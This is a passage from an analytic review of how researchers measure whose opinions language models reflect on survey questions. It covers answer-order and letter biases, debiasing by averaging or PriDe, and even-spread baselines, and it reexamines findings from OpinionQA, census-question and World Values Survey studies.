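With more options, the same calculation averages the logarithms over all the rotations. PriDe then averages the letter preferences from the sampled questions and applies the result to the rest, which the model answers only once. If all 1,498 questions in OpinionQA had four options, rotating every one would take 5,992 queries, while PriDe with a 5% sample would take about 1,720. Questions actually vary in how many options they have, so a researcher would need a separate estimate for each number of options.

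Across the 20 models, PriDe reduced the bias more than averaging did for the same amount of computation. The estimates were stable whether the sample was 2% or 20% of the questions, and an estimate from one subject worked reasonably well on others. Because each letter is tied to a position in these prompts, the estimate also includes any position preference.

PriDe's assumptions fit polls less well than quizzes. It assumes that the order of the options doesn't change the model's preference among them, but scrambling a scale may well change it. PriDe also can't produce an opinion if the model has none. For the imaginary model in the gun example, it would attribute the answers entirely to the letters and return 25% for each option, which again scores 0.87.

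Zheng and colleagues found that averaging over rotations made the answer distributions much flatter and changed even confident answers, while PriDe mostly changed answers the model had been unsure of. The flattening matters more for surveys than for quizzes, because flat distributions score well on OpinionQA's formula. A higher score after averaging may therefore come partly from the flattening.

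### OpinionQA's own check

Santurkar and colleagues tested whether their findings depended on option order. They drew one random order for each question, used it for all nine models and repeated the analysis. They report that every model's representativeness fell slightly, but that the overall trends in how the models rank and which groups they tend to match stayed the same.

Their tables support this only in part. Scores against US citizens, who make up most of the sample, fell for eight models, but davinci's rose from 0.790 to 0.803. Three of the instruction-tuned models lost about 0.05, which is not small given that the gap between the parties is usually below 0.04. The broad ranking held, and the four base models and AI21's tuned model still scored higher than OpenAI's four tuned models. One of those four, text-davinci-003, moved from last place overall to seventh.

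The results by party changed more. The table shows each model's score against Democrats minus its score against Republicans, so a positive number means the model is closer to Democrats.

| Model | Usual order | Shuffled order |
|---|---|---|
| j1-grande | −0.005 | −0.001 |
| j1-jumbo | +0.009 | −0.004 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta | +0.019 | −0.011 |
| ada | −0.001 | −0.010 |
| davinci | +0.012 | −0.003 |
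| text-ada-001 | −0.009 | −0.003 |
| text-davinci-001 | +0.011 | +0.034 |
| text-davinci-002 | +0.020 | +0.044 |
| text-davinci-003 | +0.039 | +0.047 |

Six of the nine models are closer to Democrats than to Republicans with the usual option order, but only three are with the shuffled order. Davinci, j1-jumbo and j1-grande-v2-beta become closer to Republicans. The three text-davinci models stay closer to Democrats, and the gap widens for all three, tripling for text-davinci-001.

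The paper's best-known political finding, that OpenAI's larger tuned models lean toward liberal groups, therefore still holds after the shuffle and even looks stronger. Claims about which party the other models resemble are not reliable, because their gaps were at most 0.019 before the shuffle, which moved one of them by 0.030. A gap of 0.01 or 0.02 from a single option order shouldn't count as a political leaning.

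Santurkar and colleagues suggest that scores fell partly because the human respondents had seen the options in sequence. That is plausible but doesn't explain why davinci's score rose. A single random order also can't show how much the results would vary between shuffles. Ten shuffles would have shown whether the switches of party were typical or due to chance.

### Reversed scales in the World Values Survey

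Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) reported the most detailed recent test on real survey questions in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*. They gave nine instruction-tuned models 62 questions from the World Values Survey, in the original form and with ten kinds of change. Each model answered each version 25 times, for a total of 167,400 answers. They told the models to pick one option and reply with only its label.

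Four of the changes affected the options. The researchers reversed their order, removed "Don't know", added or removed a middle option, or added a plea after the list saying that the question was important to their research and the model had better not refuse. The table shows the percentage of questions for which the distribution of the 25 answers stayed exactly the same after each change.

| Model | Order reversed | "Don't know" removed | Middle option changed | Plea added |
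|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 69 | 76 | 55 | 74 |
| Mistral-7B | 68 | 81 | 53 | 74 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 53 | 81 | 45 | 79 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50 | 73 | 60 | 82 |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 47 | 68 | 55 | 52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32 | 48 | 45 | 50 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10 | 11 | 16 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 39 | 27 | 35 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 11 | 3 | 11 |

A model that gives the same answer 25 times can easily produce an exact match, but one that varies its answers will often miss by chance, even if the researchers change nothing. The smaller models varied more when asked the same question repeatedly, so their low percentages reflect both randomness and sensitivity to the prompt. A second batch of 25 answers to the original questions would help separate the two.

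All nine models chose an option more often when it came last than when it came first. The increase ranged from 5% to more than 2,000% and was largest in Llama-3.1-8B. In this respect the models behaved more like people who hear the options read aloud than like people who read them.

It is unclear whether this is a preference for the last position or for a label, because the paper describes the reversal in two ways. In its printed example, the numbers move with the options, so "Very important" is still 1 at the bottom of the list. The text instead describes renumbering the list, which would give "Very important" the highest number. The result is good evidence of a position preference if the numbers moved with the options, but a preference for high numbers would explain it equally well if the list was renumbered.

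A prompt can also label its options inconsistently. In the prompt that *Beyond Marginal Distributions* prints, a sample question numbers "Agree strongly" as 1, but the sample answer is "4: Agree strongly". A model that follows the example could attach numbers to the wrong options. But the prompt asks for both the number and the wording, so researchers can spot answers in which the two disagree.

The other changes in Rupprecht and colleagues' study had more varied effects:

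- **Removing "Don't know"** barely affected the larger models, but Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed a weak shift toward the middle of the scale.
- **Adding a middle option** to a four-point scale drew every model toward the center. On scales with eleven options, all but the smallest model chose the middle significantly more often than chance.
- **The plea** slightly reduced refusals in some larger models and increased them in the two Chinese models, Qwen2.5-7B and Yi-1.5-6B.
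- **Changes to the question** mattered as well. Paraphrasing it did more damage than swapping in synonyms for most models, and random or mistyped characters did more than two transposed letters.

Every model except Phi-3.5-mini gave its least stable answers when the prompt combined a paraphrase with reversed options. Nearly all the models were also less stable on longer scales. A study that tests one change at a time may therefore underestimate how much its results depend on the prompt as a whole.

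### Model size and newer models

Rupprecht and colleagues conclude that larger models are generally more robust. Results within the Llama family fit this conclusion. Reversing the options left 50% of the distributions unchanged in the 70-billion-parameter model and 10% or less in the three smaller ones. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size.) The pattern is weaker across families. Reversing the options left 68% of the distributions unchanged in Mistral-7B, which is a tenth of the size of the largest Llama, and 53% in the even smaller Phi-3.5-mini. A model's training seems to matter at least as much as its size.

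A model can also give stable answers without representing people accurately. If it puts all its probability on the same option in both orders, it is perfectly stable but misrepresents a divided public.

The largest models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures are out of date. GPT-4 was already much less sensitive to option order than text-davinci-003, and it is reasonable to expect further improvement since then. But the improvement on quizzes came with fewer mistakes, as models became more confident in the right answer. Opinion questions have no right answer, so progress on quizzes is weak evidence that order no longer affects answers to polls.

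Models that reason at length before they answer might consider the options more evenly. GPT-3.5-turbo benefited only slightly from reasoning step by step, but this is weak evidence either way because its developers hadn't trained it to reason like that. Anyone who publishes survey results for a current model can test this by reversing the options and asking again.

### Shuffle the options or only reverse them?

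Options without a natural order, such as a list of national problems, can simply be shuffled. Shuffling ordinal options makes the results harder to interpret, because if a model's answers change when it gets the list "Not too much, A great deal, A fair amount, Not at all", the cause could be a letter preference or the scrambled scale.

Reversing the options keeps the scale intact and matches what some of Pew's respondents saw, but it doesn't fully cancel a letter preference. With four options, "A great deal" is only ever A or D, and "A fair amount" is only ever B or C. A model that always picks A would split evenly between the two ends of the scale and look like a polarized public. One that always picks B would split evenly between the two middle options and look moderate. On the gun question, these two models would score 0.80 and 0.77, respectively.

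Rotating the options is a useful compromise. A rotated list such as "A fair amount, Not too much, Not at all, A great deal" breaks the scale in only one place, and the four rotations together pair every option with every letter. Another possibility is to keep the options in order and move the letters. This preserves the scale but makes the prompt look odd, and shuffling the letters lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy on MMLU from 67.2% to 63.9%.

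Researchers also have to decide where to put "Refused" or "Don't know". Rupprecht and colleagues' example reverses the whole list, which puts "Don't know" at the top. A model that tends to pick the first option could then choose it more often for reasons unrelated to the question. Keeping that option last in both orders avoids the problem.

The usual and reversed orders are the better pair for the main score, because a human respondent might have seen either one. Researchers should publish both scores as well as their average, and report how closely the model's two answer distributions agree. Rotating the options on a sample of about a hundred questions would show how much of the average is due to the option letters.

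## Whose opinions the scores point to, and the case that they reflect near-random answers

Santurkar and colleagues compared the answers of nine language models and 60 human groups with those of the whole US sample. With no persona in the prompt, every model was further from the American public than any of the human groups was. Most models agreed with the public about as well as Democrats agree with Republicans on climate change.

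When compared with US citizens, who make up most of the sample, the four base models scored 0.79 to 0.82, OpenAI's four tuned models scored 0.70 to 0.76, and AI21's tuned model scored 0.80. OpenAI's tuning was meant to suit its models to people, but the tuned models matched citizens' opinions less closely than the base models did.

### Which Americans the models resembled

The table gives scores for two base models and two tuned ones, all from OpenAI, with the options in their usual order.

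| Group | ada (base) | davinci (base) | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.772 | 0.734 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.763 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.767 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.833 | 0.801 | 0.758 | 0.692 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.807 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.708 |
| Less than high school | 0.835 | 0.801 | 0.750 | 0.684 |
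| Postgraduate | 0.800 | 0.775 | 0.766 | 0.716 |

The base models were closest to moderates and to people with low incomes and little schooling. Among religious groups, they were closest to Protestants and Roman Catholics. Two of the tuned models were closest to liberals, the wealthy and the well educated. Santurkar and colleagues describe OpenAI's tuned models in general this way, but the description fits these two best. Text-ada-001, a small tuned model, was marginally closest to conservatives. Both text-ada-001 and text-davinci-001 matched the lowest income group better than the highest.

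"Closest to liberals" is also a relative description. Text-davinci-003 scored lower than ada for every group in the table, and the gap was smallest for liberals, at 0.721 to ada's 0.798.

Santurkar and colleagues point out that the groups nearest to the tuned models resemble the crowdworkers OpenAI described in an earlier paper, who were mostly young and college-educated, with almost none aged 65 or over. The resemblance is suggestive, but OpenAI hasn't published who rated the answers for its commercial models, and Santurkar and colleagues say they cannot conclude that their method recovers the raters' views.

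The OpinionQA paper also lists groups that all the models represented poorly, including people aged 65 and over, widowed people and frequent churchgoers. The evidence for this is uneven. Ada scored 0.800 for the oldest group and 0.828 for the youngest, but text-davinci-003's scores for the four age groups were within 0.006 of each other. All four base models matched people who attend services more than once a week slightly better than those who never attend.

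A model's closest group could also change with the topic. Santurkar and colleagues measured this by finding the group each model was closest to overall, then calculating the share of topics on which that group was also the closest. They averaged this share over attributes such as income, religion and ideology. Ada was the most consistent model at 0.62, text-davinci-003 scored 0.58, and text-ada-001 was the least consistent at 0.39. Even text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were closest to conservatives on religion. A label such as "liberal" therefore describes an average over topics and may not hold for a particular one.

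### Which countries the Anthropic model resembled

Durmus and colleagues tested one Anthropic model on GlobalOpinionQA. Its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia, and some European and South American countries. The researchers think the likely cause is the training data, because most of the text was in English and most of the people who rated the model's responses were North American.

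They could not separate those influences with a single finished model, but they compared versions with different amounts of training on human ratings. To their surprise, they found that the amount had no strong effect on which countries' opinions the answers resembled. This makes the raters a less likely explanation than the text, though the same developer built every version.

### Nearly all the probability on one option

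text-davinci-003 scores low partly because it tends to put more than 99% of its probability on one option. Santurkar and colleagues checked whether that option was some group's most common answer. They sharpened each group's distribution by shifting almost all of its weight to the group's most common answer, then compared the model with the real and sharpened distributions on contentious topics. The model's answers were close to the sharpened distributions for liberals and moderates.

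The Anthropic model also put most of its probability on one answer to some questions. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important, it gave "A strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose that answer. When asked about sex between unmarried adults, it put 0.8% on "Morally unacceptable", which about 31% of Americans chose, and 67% on "Depends on the situation".

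Later work suggests that concentrated answers are a general drawback of instruction tuning. In SimBench, where every prompt names the population to predict, Hu and colleagues found that tuning improved predictions on questions where people mostly agree and worsened them where people are divided. Their explanation is that tuned models follow instructions better, which improves predictions, but also spread their answers less, which worsens predictions when people are divided.

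### Reasons to doubt that the scores measure opinion

Of the nine models tested, ada matched the opinions of US citizens most closely, even though it was the least capable base model, with 350 million parameters against davinci's 175 billion. One would not expect this result if representativeness measured a grasp of public opinion.

The base models' refusal rates of 13% to 21% may also reflect near-random answers. On a question with four answers plus "Refused", a model that gave every letter an equal chance would choose "Refused" 20% of the time. It seems unlikely that a model that merely continues text would be so reluctant to discuss guns or driverless cars. Two of the tuned models, j1-grande-v2-beta and text-ada-001, had rates of 13% and 16%, and only the three text-davinci models were near the human rate.

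Giving every answer letter an equal chance would also explain ada's high score, because an even spread scores well on OpinionQA's formula. Suh and colleagues found an average distance of 0.178 between human answers and an even spread on a subset of about 500 OpinionQA questions, equivalent to a score of 0.82. On a 500-question subset, ada scored 0.826 against the public. The comparison is rough because Suh and colleagues averaged over separate groups, but the results are so close that little of ada's score is likely to reflect information about American opinion.

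### The census questions

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, tested this suspicion by putting 25 multiple-choice questions from the 2019 American Community Survey to 43 models. The US Census Bureau runs this survey every year, and the questions covered topics such as sex, age, schooling, health insurance, military service and income. The models ranged from 110 million to 175 billion parameters and included GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-4 and several versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. The human figures came from about 3.2 million people's answers.

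The researchers used OpinionQA's prompt format and read the letter probabilities in the same way. They then measured how evenly each distribution was spread, using normalized entropy:

**normalized entropy = −(sum of p × log p over all options) ÷ log(number of options)**

Here *p* is the share or probability of one option. Normalized entropy is 0 when one option has a share of 100% and 1 when all options have equal shares. On the gun question, it is 0.95 for the invented public's split of 40%, 25%, 20% and 15%, and 0.50 for the model's split of 55% and 45%.

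The entropy of people's census answers varies widely from question to question. Men and women are almost equal in number, so the question about sex has an entropy near 1. Most people answer "No" when asked whether they have given birth in the past 12 months, so that question's entropy is far lower. Each base model, by contrast, had much the same entropy on every question, and larger models had higher entropy regardless of the question. Entropy varied much more between models than between questions, which suggests that the content of the questions had little to do with the answers.

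### A-bias and the order-averaged answers

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected a preference for certain letters. They asked each question with its options in every possible order, keeping A at the top of the list, and defined:

**A-bias = average probability of the letter A over all orders − 1 ÷ number of options**

In the earlier example of a yes-or-no question, a model gave A a probability of 0.80 in one order and 0.60 in the other, an average of 0.70. Without a bias, the average would be 0.50, because each answer is labeled A in one of the two orders, so the A-bias is 0.20. A model that always picked A would have an A-bias of 0.50, and one that never did would have −0.50.

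Every model showed substantial A-bias. It was strongest in models with up to a few billion parameters, some of which chose A almost all the time. Instruction tuning did not reduce it. Reversing the options on the question about sex could change GPT-2's answers from mostly male to mostly female.

The researchers also shuffled the letters independently of the options in several families of base models, to separate a preference for a letter from a preference for a position. Both preferences were statistically significant on most questions, but the preference for the letter A was stronger, particularly in small models. The researchers guessed that models favored A because it is a common first word in English sentences. When they replaced B with I, which is even more common as a first word, small models preferred I instead. Using letters of similar frequency, such as R, S and N, weakened the letter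 preference somewhat but strengthened the position preference.

The researchers also averaged each model's answers over the same reordered prompts. They used every order for questions with up to six options and at most 5,000 orders for questions with more, but at most 50 for OpenAI's models because of the cost.

After averaging, the base models' normalized entropy was close to 1 for every question and model size. The apparent link between size and entropy disappeared, so it had come from letter and position preferences. The tuned models' entropy varied more from question to question but was still generally higher than the census figure.

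Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then compared each model's averaged answers with those of the whole country, those of each of the 50 states, and an even spread across the options. They used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which ignores the order of options, because most census answers have no natural order. All 43 models were closer to the even spread than to the country or any state. Tuning clearly brought answers closer to the census only in the largest models. Even GPT-4, which came closest to the census, was closer to it than to the even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions. Eight variations of the prompt produced much the same results on the open models.

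The researchers also had models fill in whole questionnaires, with each prompt including the answers given so far. They generated 100,000 completed forms per model, or 500 for GPT-4, and trained a classifier to distinguish them from real census records. The classifier was right more than 90% of the time for every model, so asking the questions in sequence did not produce realistic responses either.

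### Why even answers resemble divided groups

If a model gives every option the same probability on every question, its distance from each group depends only on how far that group's answers are from an even spread. The group with the most evenly spread answers will get the highest score, and the model will seem to represent that group best.

The table shows this for the gun question with three invented groups. One is divided, one mostly answers "A great deal", and one mostly answers "Not at all". The last two columns give the scores for an even spread of answers and for a model that leans slightly toward "A great deal" (31%, 27%, 23% and 19%).

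| Group | Shares, from "A great deal" to "Not at all" | Normalized entropy | Score of an even spread | Score of the leaning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided | 40%, 25%, 20%, 15% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Mostly "A great deal" | 70%, 20%, 7%, 3% | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Mostly "Not at all" | 3%, 7%, 20%, 70% | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

The even spread scores equally well against the two groups with opposite opinions, and better against the divided group. The leaning model's answers do contain some information, but it also scores best against the divided group. Differences between the groups hide its lean until we subtract the even spread's score for each group, which leaves +0.07, +0.07 and −0.07.

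Entropy is only an approximate guide to a group's advantage under OpinionQA's formula, because the Wasserstein distance also depends on where the answers fall. Normalized entropy is 0.5 both for a group split equally between the two ends of a four-point scale and for a group split equally between "A great deal" and "A fair amount". An even spread of answers scores 0.83 against the first group and 0.67 against the second. A group therefore benefits from answers that are balanced around the middle of the scale as well as varied.

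As this reasoning predicts, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found in the census data that every model seemed closer to states whose answers were more evenly spread. This was true even before the researchers averaged over orders.

They repeated the analysis on the surveys behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, using each benchmark's own groups and scoring formula. Again a group's score rose with the entropy of its answers, especially after averaging, and the models' answers were closer to an even spread than to those of any American group or any country. This accounts well for how Santurkar and colleagues had found groups to rank in base models. On Pew's questions, people with low incomes, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics have the most evenly spread answers within their categories. People aged 65 and over and widowed people have the least evenly spread answers by age and marital status,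 so a model that answered at random would produce the same ranking.

Near-even answers may also explain the topic scores. If the same groups are the most divided on most subjects, a model that gives near-even answers will be closest to those groups on most topics. The base models' high consistency would then result from how Americans' opinions are divided.

### How far the explanation reaches

Census questions ask for facts about a person, such as sex or income, rather than opinions, and the standard prompt does not describe a person. Equal probabilities for "Male" and "Female" are therefore a reasonable answer. Equal probabilities are a poor answer to the question about giving birth, but a model with no reason to imagine a typical American need not produce the census figures. On their own, the census results would be weak evidence about attitudes to guns or religion. The repetition on the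 two sets of opinion surveys matters more, because a model trained on human writing could be expected to lean one way on those questions.

High entropy after averaging can also arise in two ways. One model might give "Yes" and "No" 50% each in both orders. Another might put 99% on the letter A in both orders, and so be almost certain of "Yes" in one and "No" in the other. The two models have identical order-averaged answers, which show that neither has a stable preference, but not that the second model's answers look random to someone who asks the question once.

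The evidence is weakest for OpenAI's tuned models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the shift toward liberal, educated and wealthy groups could come from models preferring certain answer letters and positions. But they had no budget to run OpenAI's models on the opinion surveys, so they never tested the models in which Santurkar and colleagues had found the shift.

Santurkar and colleagues' test with shuffled options provides a partial check. If text-davinci-003 were answering at random, shuffling should have left it closest to groups whose answers are evenly divided, such as moderates and people with little schooling. But it scored higher for liberals (0.708) than for moderates (0.687) or the very conservative (0.639), and higher for postgraduates (0.703) than for people who had not finished high school (0.664).

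Random but confident answers don't seem to produce a liberal lean by themselves. They might if liberals and graduates tend to favor the middle of the scale, because a model that puts all its probability on one random option scores highest with groups that do. With shuffled options, text-ada-001 had the lowest overall score of the nine models, 0.656, which is hard to get without concentrating on options that have little to do with public opinion. Yet it was closer to moderates than to liberals, and closer to the least educated than to postgraduates. A single shuffle cannot settle the matter, but the lean in the larger tuned models looks real.

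Three of the models that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran on Pew's questions were also exceptions. Before the researchers averaged out order effects, the scores of Llama 2 70B Chat and two Llama 3 Instruct models, which were trained with the most computing power, did not follow the groups' entropy. The researchers conclude that the entropy pattern holds for all models once order effects are removed. But the exceptions are the models most like those that came later, so the explanation may not hold for newer models.

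### Newer models against an even spread

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, give a recent example of a misleading group score. They used OpinionQA's formula to rank 66 countries and regions by how closely the answers of OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an open model, matched those of each population in the World Values Survey. The prompt named no country and asked the model to state a percentage for each option. Mongolia came second, ahead of every English-speaking country except the United States, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. It ranked so high because Mongolians' answers are spread unusually evenly across the options.

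Their results include the score of an even spread for three countries:

| Country | Even spread | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.1-70B | OLMo-3.1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mongolia | 0.863 | 0.879 | 0.875 | 0.888 |
| United States | 0.800 | 0.905 | 0.906 | 0.892 |
| Myanmar | 0.750 | 0.783 | 0.772 | 0.767 |

OLMo's raw scores for how well it represents Mongolians and Americans are almost equal, partly because spreading answers evenly across the options already scores 0.863 for Mongolia. OLMo closes less than a fifth of the gap between that score and a perfect one. For the United States, each of the three models closes about half of the equivalent gap. Myanmar's low scores also partly reflect how its people answer, though the models improve little on an even spread there too.

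The comparison removes Mongolia's apparent advantage and confirms that these models match American answers far better than equal shares would. This match gives some support to the American tilt that Durmus and colleagues reported, though their scores had no such baseline.

Liu and colleagues propose correcting the ranking by mixing the stated percentages with the letter probabilities. Mongolia then ranks tenth for OLMo. Across six models, Mongolia falls an average of 11.3 places and the Netherlands rises an average of 15.2, while the United States and Northern Ireland stay in the top two for every model. Subtracting the even-spread score would be simpler and address the cause more directly.

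These newer tuned models assign far from even probabilities to the answer letters. With no country named, their normalized entropy averaged 0.17 for Qwen, 0.42 for OLMo and 0.51 for Llama, compared with 0.77 for people. The more obvious fault in any single answer from models like these is overconfidence. The figures come from only one order of the options, so they don't show how much of that confidence would remain after averaging over different orders.

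*Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) tests, question by question, whether GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers differ significantly from those of human groups named in the prompt. The more evenly people's answers were spread, the more groups the model failed to match, and on the most divided questions it matched almost none. Near-random answers would have produced the opposite result. The model is old and the prompts used personas, but we would expect this pattern from a model that concentrates its answers on one option.

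The probabilities that base models assign to the answer letters are still often close to an even spread. The best base model scored 15.9 out of 100 on SimBench, where an even spread scores 0, even though the prompts described the population.

The lettered format may be partly responsible. *Emulate or Estimate?* uses 59 four-option questions about the economy from one of OpinionQA's polls, but has the models answer in their own words, as a participant in an interview would. Another model then assigns each reply to one of Pew's options. Converted to OpinionQA's scale, the results without a demographic persona are:

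| Model pair | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Olmo-3-32B | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Even spread, for comparison | 0.82 | 0.82 |

All three base models beat the even spread, so their training gave them some information about what Americans think of the economy. When the researchers read letter probabilities instead, the Qwen3-14B base model did about as well as an even spread. Near-even letter probabilities alone therefore don't show that a base model has learned nothing about opinion.

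The advantage depends on the measure, however. By total variation distance, which ignores the order of the options, the base models' written answers scored within 0.015 of the even spread, and one model was slightly worse. Their answers tended to fall near the right part of the scale, but the share for each option was not accurate. Two of the tuned models did worse than the even spread on both measures, again because their answers were too alike. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from 2026, scored 0.92 on the same questions, but it was estimating the public's percentages rather than answering the poll.

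Researchers continue to publish scores by group. *Mind the Gap* (2026) applies the representativeness score to Asian publics, and *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) gives scores out of 100 for five 2024-generation models. In one set of those scores, Americans aged 65 and over are still the worst-matched age group on average, at 82.7 against 85.1 for the youngest. For Claude 3.5, however, the four age groups are half a point apart. Its larger gap is by education, with 88.8 for people who did not finish high school and 93.7 for those with some college. The base models that Santurkar and colleagues tested had the reverse pattern, matching the least educated most closely. To find out how much of the five-point gap is due to Claude, one would have to subtract from each group's score the score that an even spread of answers would get for that group.

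## How the wording of the question and instructions changes answers

OpinionQA's standard prompt gives the model a question and its options but no instructions. Rewording the question, or first telling the model to select one option, could change the model's opinion distribution.

How to interpret a shift in a model's answers depends on what changed in the prompt. Some changes, such as replacing "not allow" with "forbid" or adding a middle option, shift people's answers too. People can mostly read past typos and scrambled letters, so a shift caused by typos counts against using the model as a stand-in for people. The effect of instructions is harder to judge, because researchers write them for the model and poll respondents never saw them.

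### Leading questions and typos

Tjuatja and colleagues compared how models react to meaningful changes and to typos. From questions in the OpinionQA pool they built 2,578 pairs, each with an original and a modified version. In 739 of the pairs, the modification is one that earlier studies had found to affect people:

| What differs between the versions | Pairs | Answers counted | What people tend to do |
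|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question or leading statement | 176 | Agreement with the statement | Agree more when the question leads them |
| "Allow" or "forbid" | 40 | "No" to allowing, "yes" to forbidding | Refuse to allow more readily than they forbid |
| Options in usual or reversed order | 271 | The option that originally came first | Choose it more when it comes first |
| With or without "Don't know" | 126 | The middle option | Choose the middle less when "Don't know" is available |
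| With or without a middle option | 126 | The options on either side of the middle | Choose these more when there is no middle |

The other 1,839 pairs contain misspellings. The researchers changed an occasional letter at random, swapped two letters inside each longer word, or scrambled all the letters between a word's first and last. In a question about whether private citizens may fly drones, for example, the last method turns "private citizens" into "pvarite citziens".

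In one pair of questions, the original asks whether the country is more united or more divided than before the coronavirus outbreak. The leading version begins "Wouldn't you agree" and asks for a yes or no on whether the country is "more united". Each model answers each version 50 times, with each answer sampled from the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters.

Suppose, in an invented example, that a model answers "more united" 10 times out of 50 on the original question and "yes" 18 times out of 50 on the leading version. The change is +8, in the direction people move. If the model answers "more united" 16 times when the original question has scrambled letters, that is a change of +6 with no change in meaning, so most of the model's apparent tendency to agree could be instability. Tjuatja and colleagues average the changes over all pairs of one type and test whether the average differs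 from zero. A model that reacted as people do would move in the human direction on all five effects and give the same answers when the only change is a typo.

All nine models date from 2023. Six were versions of Meta's Llama 2, in three sizes, each as a base model and as a chat model tuned on human ratings. The other three were two versions of GPT-3.5 and Solar, an instruction-tuned version of the largest Llama 2. None matched the human pattern on all five effects, and typos significantly changed the answers of every model. The base version of Llama 2 70B came closest to the human pattern, but typos still shifted its answers on three of the five question types. Larger models were not consistently more human-like, and letting the models explain their reasoning before answering made little difference.

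Tuning on human ratings made the Llama 2 models less like survey respondents. The chat versions reacted less than the base versions to most of the meaningful changes, especially leading questions and "forbid", but most of the models tuned on human ratings reacted more than the base models to the middle option. The chat versions also reacted more to typos. Across three sizes, five question types and three kinds of typo, typos had a significant effect on both the base model and its chat version in 27 of 45 comparisons. The effect was larger in the chat model in 21 of those 27, and 68% larger on average. Resisting leading questions is arguably good in an assistant, but it makes the model a worse substitute for people who are swayed by them.

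Typos push answers in one direction instead of just making them noisier, probably because a scrambled word breaks into different tokens from the correct one. A model that cannot interpret part of the question as a result may default to a letter or position it tends to choose. Tjuatja and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The nine models' OpinionQA representativeness scores, calculated on the original questions, didn't predict which models would react to wording changes as people do. Llama 2 70B ranked first on both measures, but the two GPT-3.5 models had nearly identical scores and reacted very differently. A model can therefore match the public's percentages on Pew's wording and still poorly predict what the public would say if Pew changed the wording, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to use models to test drafts of a questionnaire.

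Changes in wording have less effect on people who are sure of their opinions. In the models they tested, Tjuatja and colleagues found no consistent link between uncertainty, measured as the normalized entropy of an answer, and how far the answer shifted.

Averages can hide large changes in individual answers. If a model moves by +20 on half the questions and −20 on the other half, its average change is zero, so a chat model that "reacted less" may only have reacted less consistently. The researchers also relied on earlier studies of people instead of asking people their modified questions. This is a weakness for "forbid", where studies of people don't always find the gap. That set has only 40 pairs, and the published example changes more than the verb, since one version calls voting a privilege that can be limited and the other calls it a fundamental right. The finding about typos is more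 reliable because its only assumption about people is that they can read past them.

### Instructions before the question

Santurkar and colleagues tested whether adding instructions to the prompt would change their results on the 500 questions they had chosen to test persona prompts. The first addition was an instruction to read the question carefully and select one option. The second was the same instruction followed by a dummy question with placeholder text, to which the answer was C. The table shows each model's representativeness with the usual prompt and with the dummy example.

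| Model | Usual prompt | Instruction and example | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 0.826 | 0.832 | 1st to 5th |
| j1-jumbo | 0.819 | 0.843 | 2nd to 4th |
| j1-grande | 0.815 | 0.849 | None (3rd) |
| j1-grande-v2-beta | 0.804 | 0.853 | 4th to 1st |
| davinci | 0.793 | 0.852 | 5th to 2nd |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.764 | 0.753 | None (6th) |
| text-davinci-001 | 0.717 | 0.730 | None (7th) |
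| text-ada-001 | 0.710 | 0.689 | None (8th) |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.699 | 0.684 | None (9th) |

The bottom four models, OpenAI's tuned models, remain below the rest, but the order of the top five almost exactly reverses. Santurkar and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the relative ranking of the models stays the same.

Davinci's rise helps explain why ada, the least capable base model, had looked the most representative. An even spread of answers scores roughly 0.82 on these questions, so davinci was below that level with the usual prompt and above it when instructions were added. Most of the change can't be due to the dummy answer, C, though it might have drawn some models toward that letter. The instruction without any example raised davinci to 0.844 and j1-grande to 0.848, while ada stayed at about 0.83. It seems that the usual prompt didn't make the task clear enough for the stronger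 base models, and that ada had little to gain from instructions.

The comparison between age groups held up better. Ada and davinci both matched people aged 65 and over least well, whichever prompt they got.

In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) found that newer models also often changed their answers when the prompt changed. They put 206 questions from the World Values Survey to open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, including the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They compared a plain instruction, a prompt that began the model's reply with "Certainly! I would select option", and a prompt with a trivial example about which animal lives in water. The larger models changed their answers less, but the researchers still recommend using several prompts.

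In most cases, a base model's top answer changed more often than its tuned counterpart's, although the base model's probabilities moved less. The base model's options were close to tied, so a small shift in probability could change which one ranked first. Which model looks more stable can therefore depend on whether a study counts changed answers or measures the distance between distributions. OpinionQA's score uses the whole distribution, so a change in the top answer may hardly affect it.

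Shen and colleagues also found that models that are more sensitive to changes in the instructions tend to be more sensitive to the order and labels of the options. The correlation across models was 0.90 when they took answers from the probabilities of the option letters and measured sensitivity by counting changed answers. A model that fails a test with reversed options is therefore unlikely to pass one with reworded instructions.

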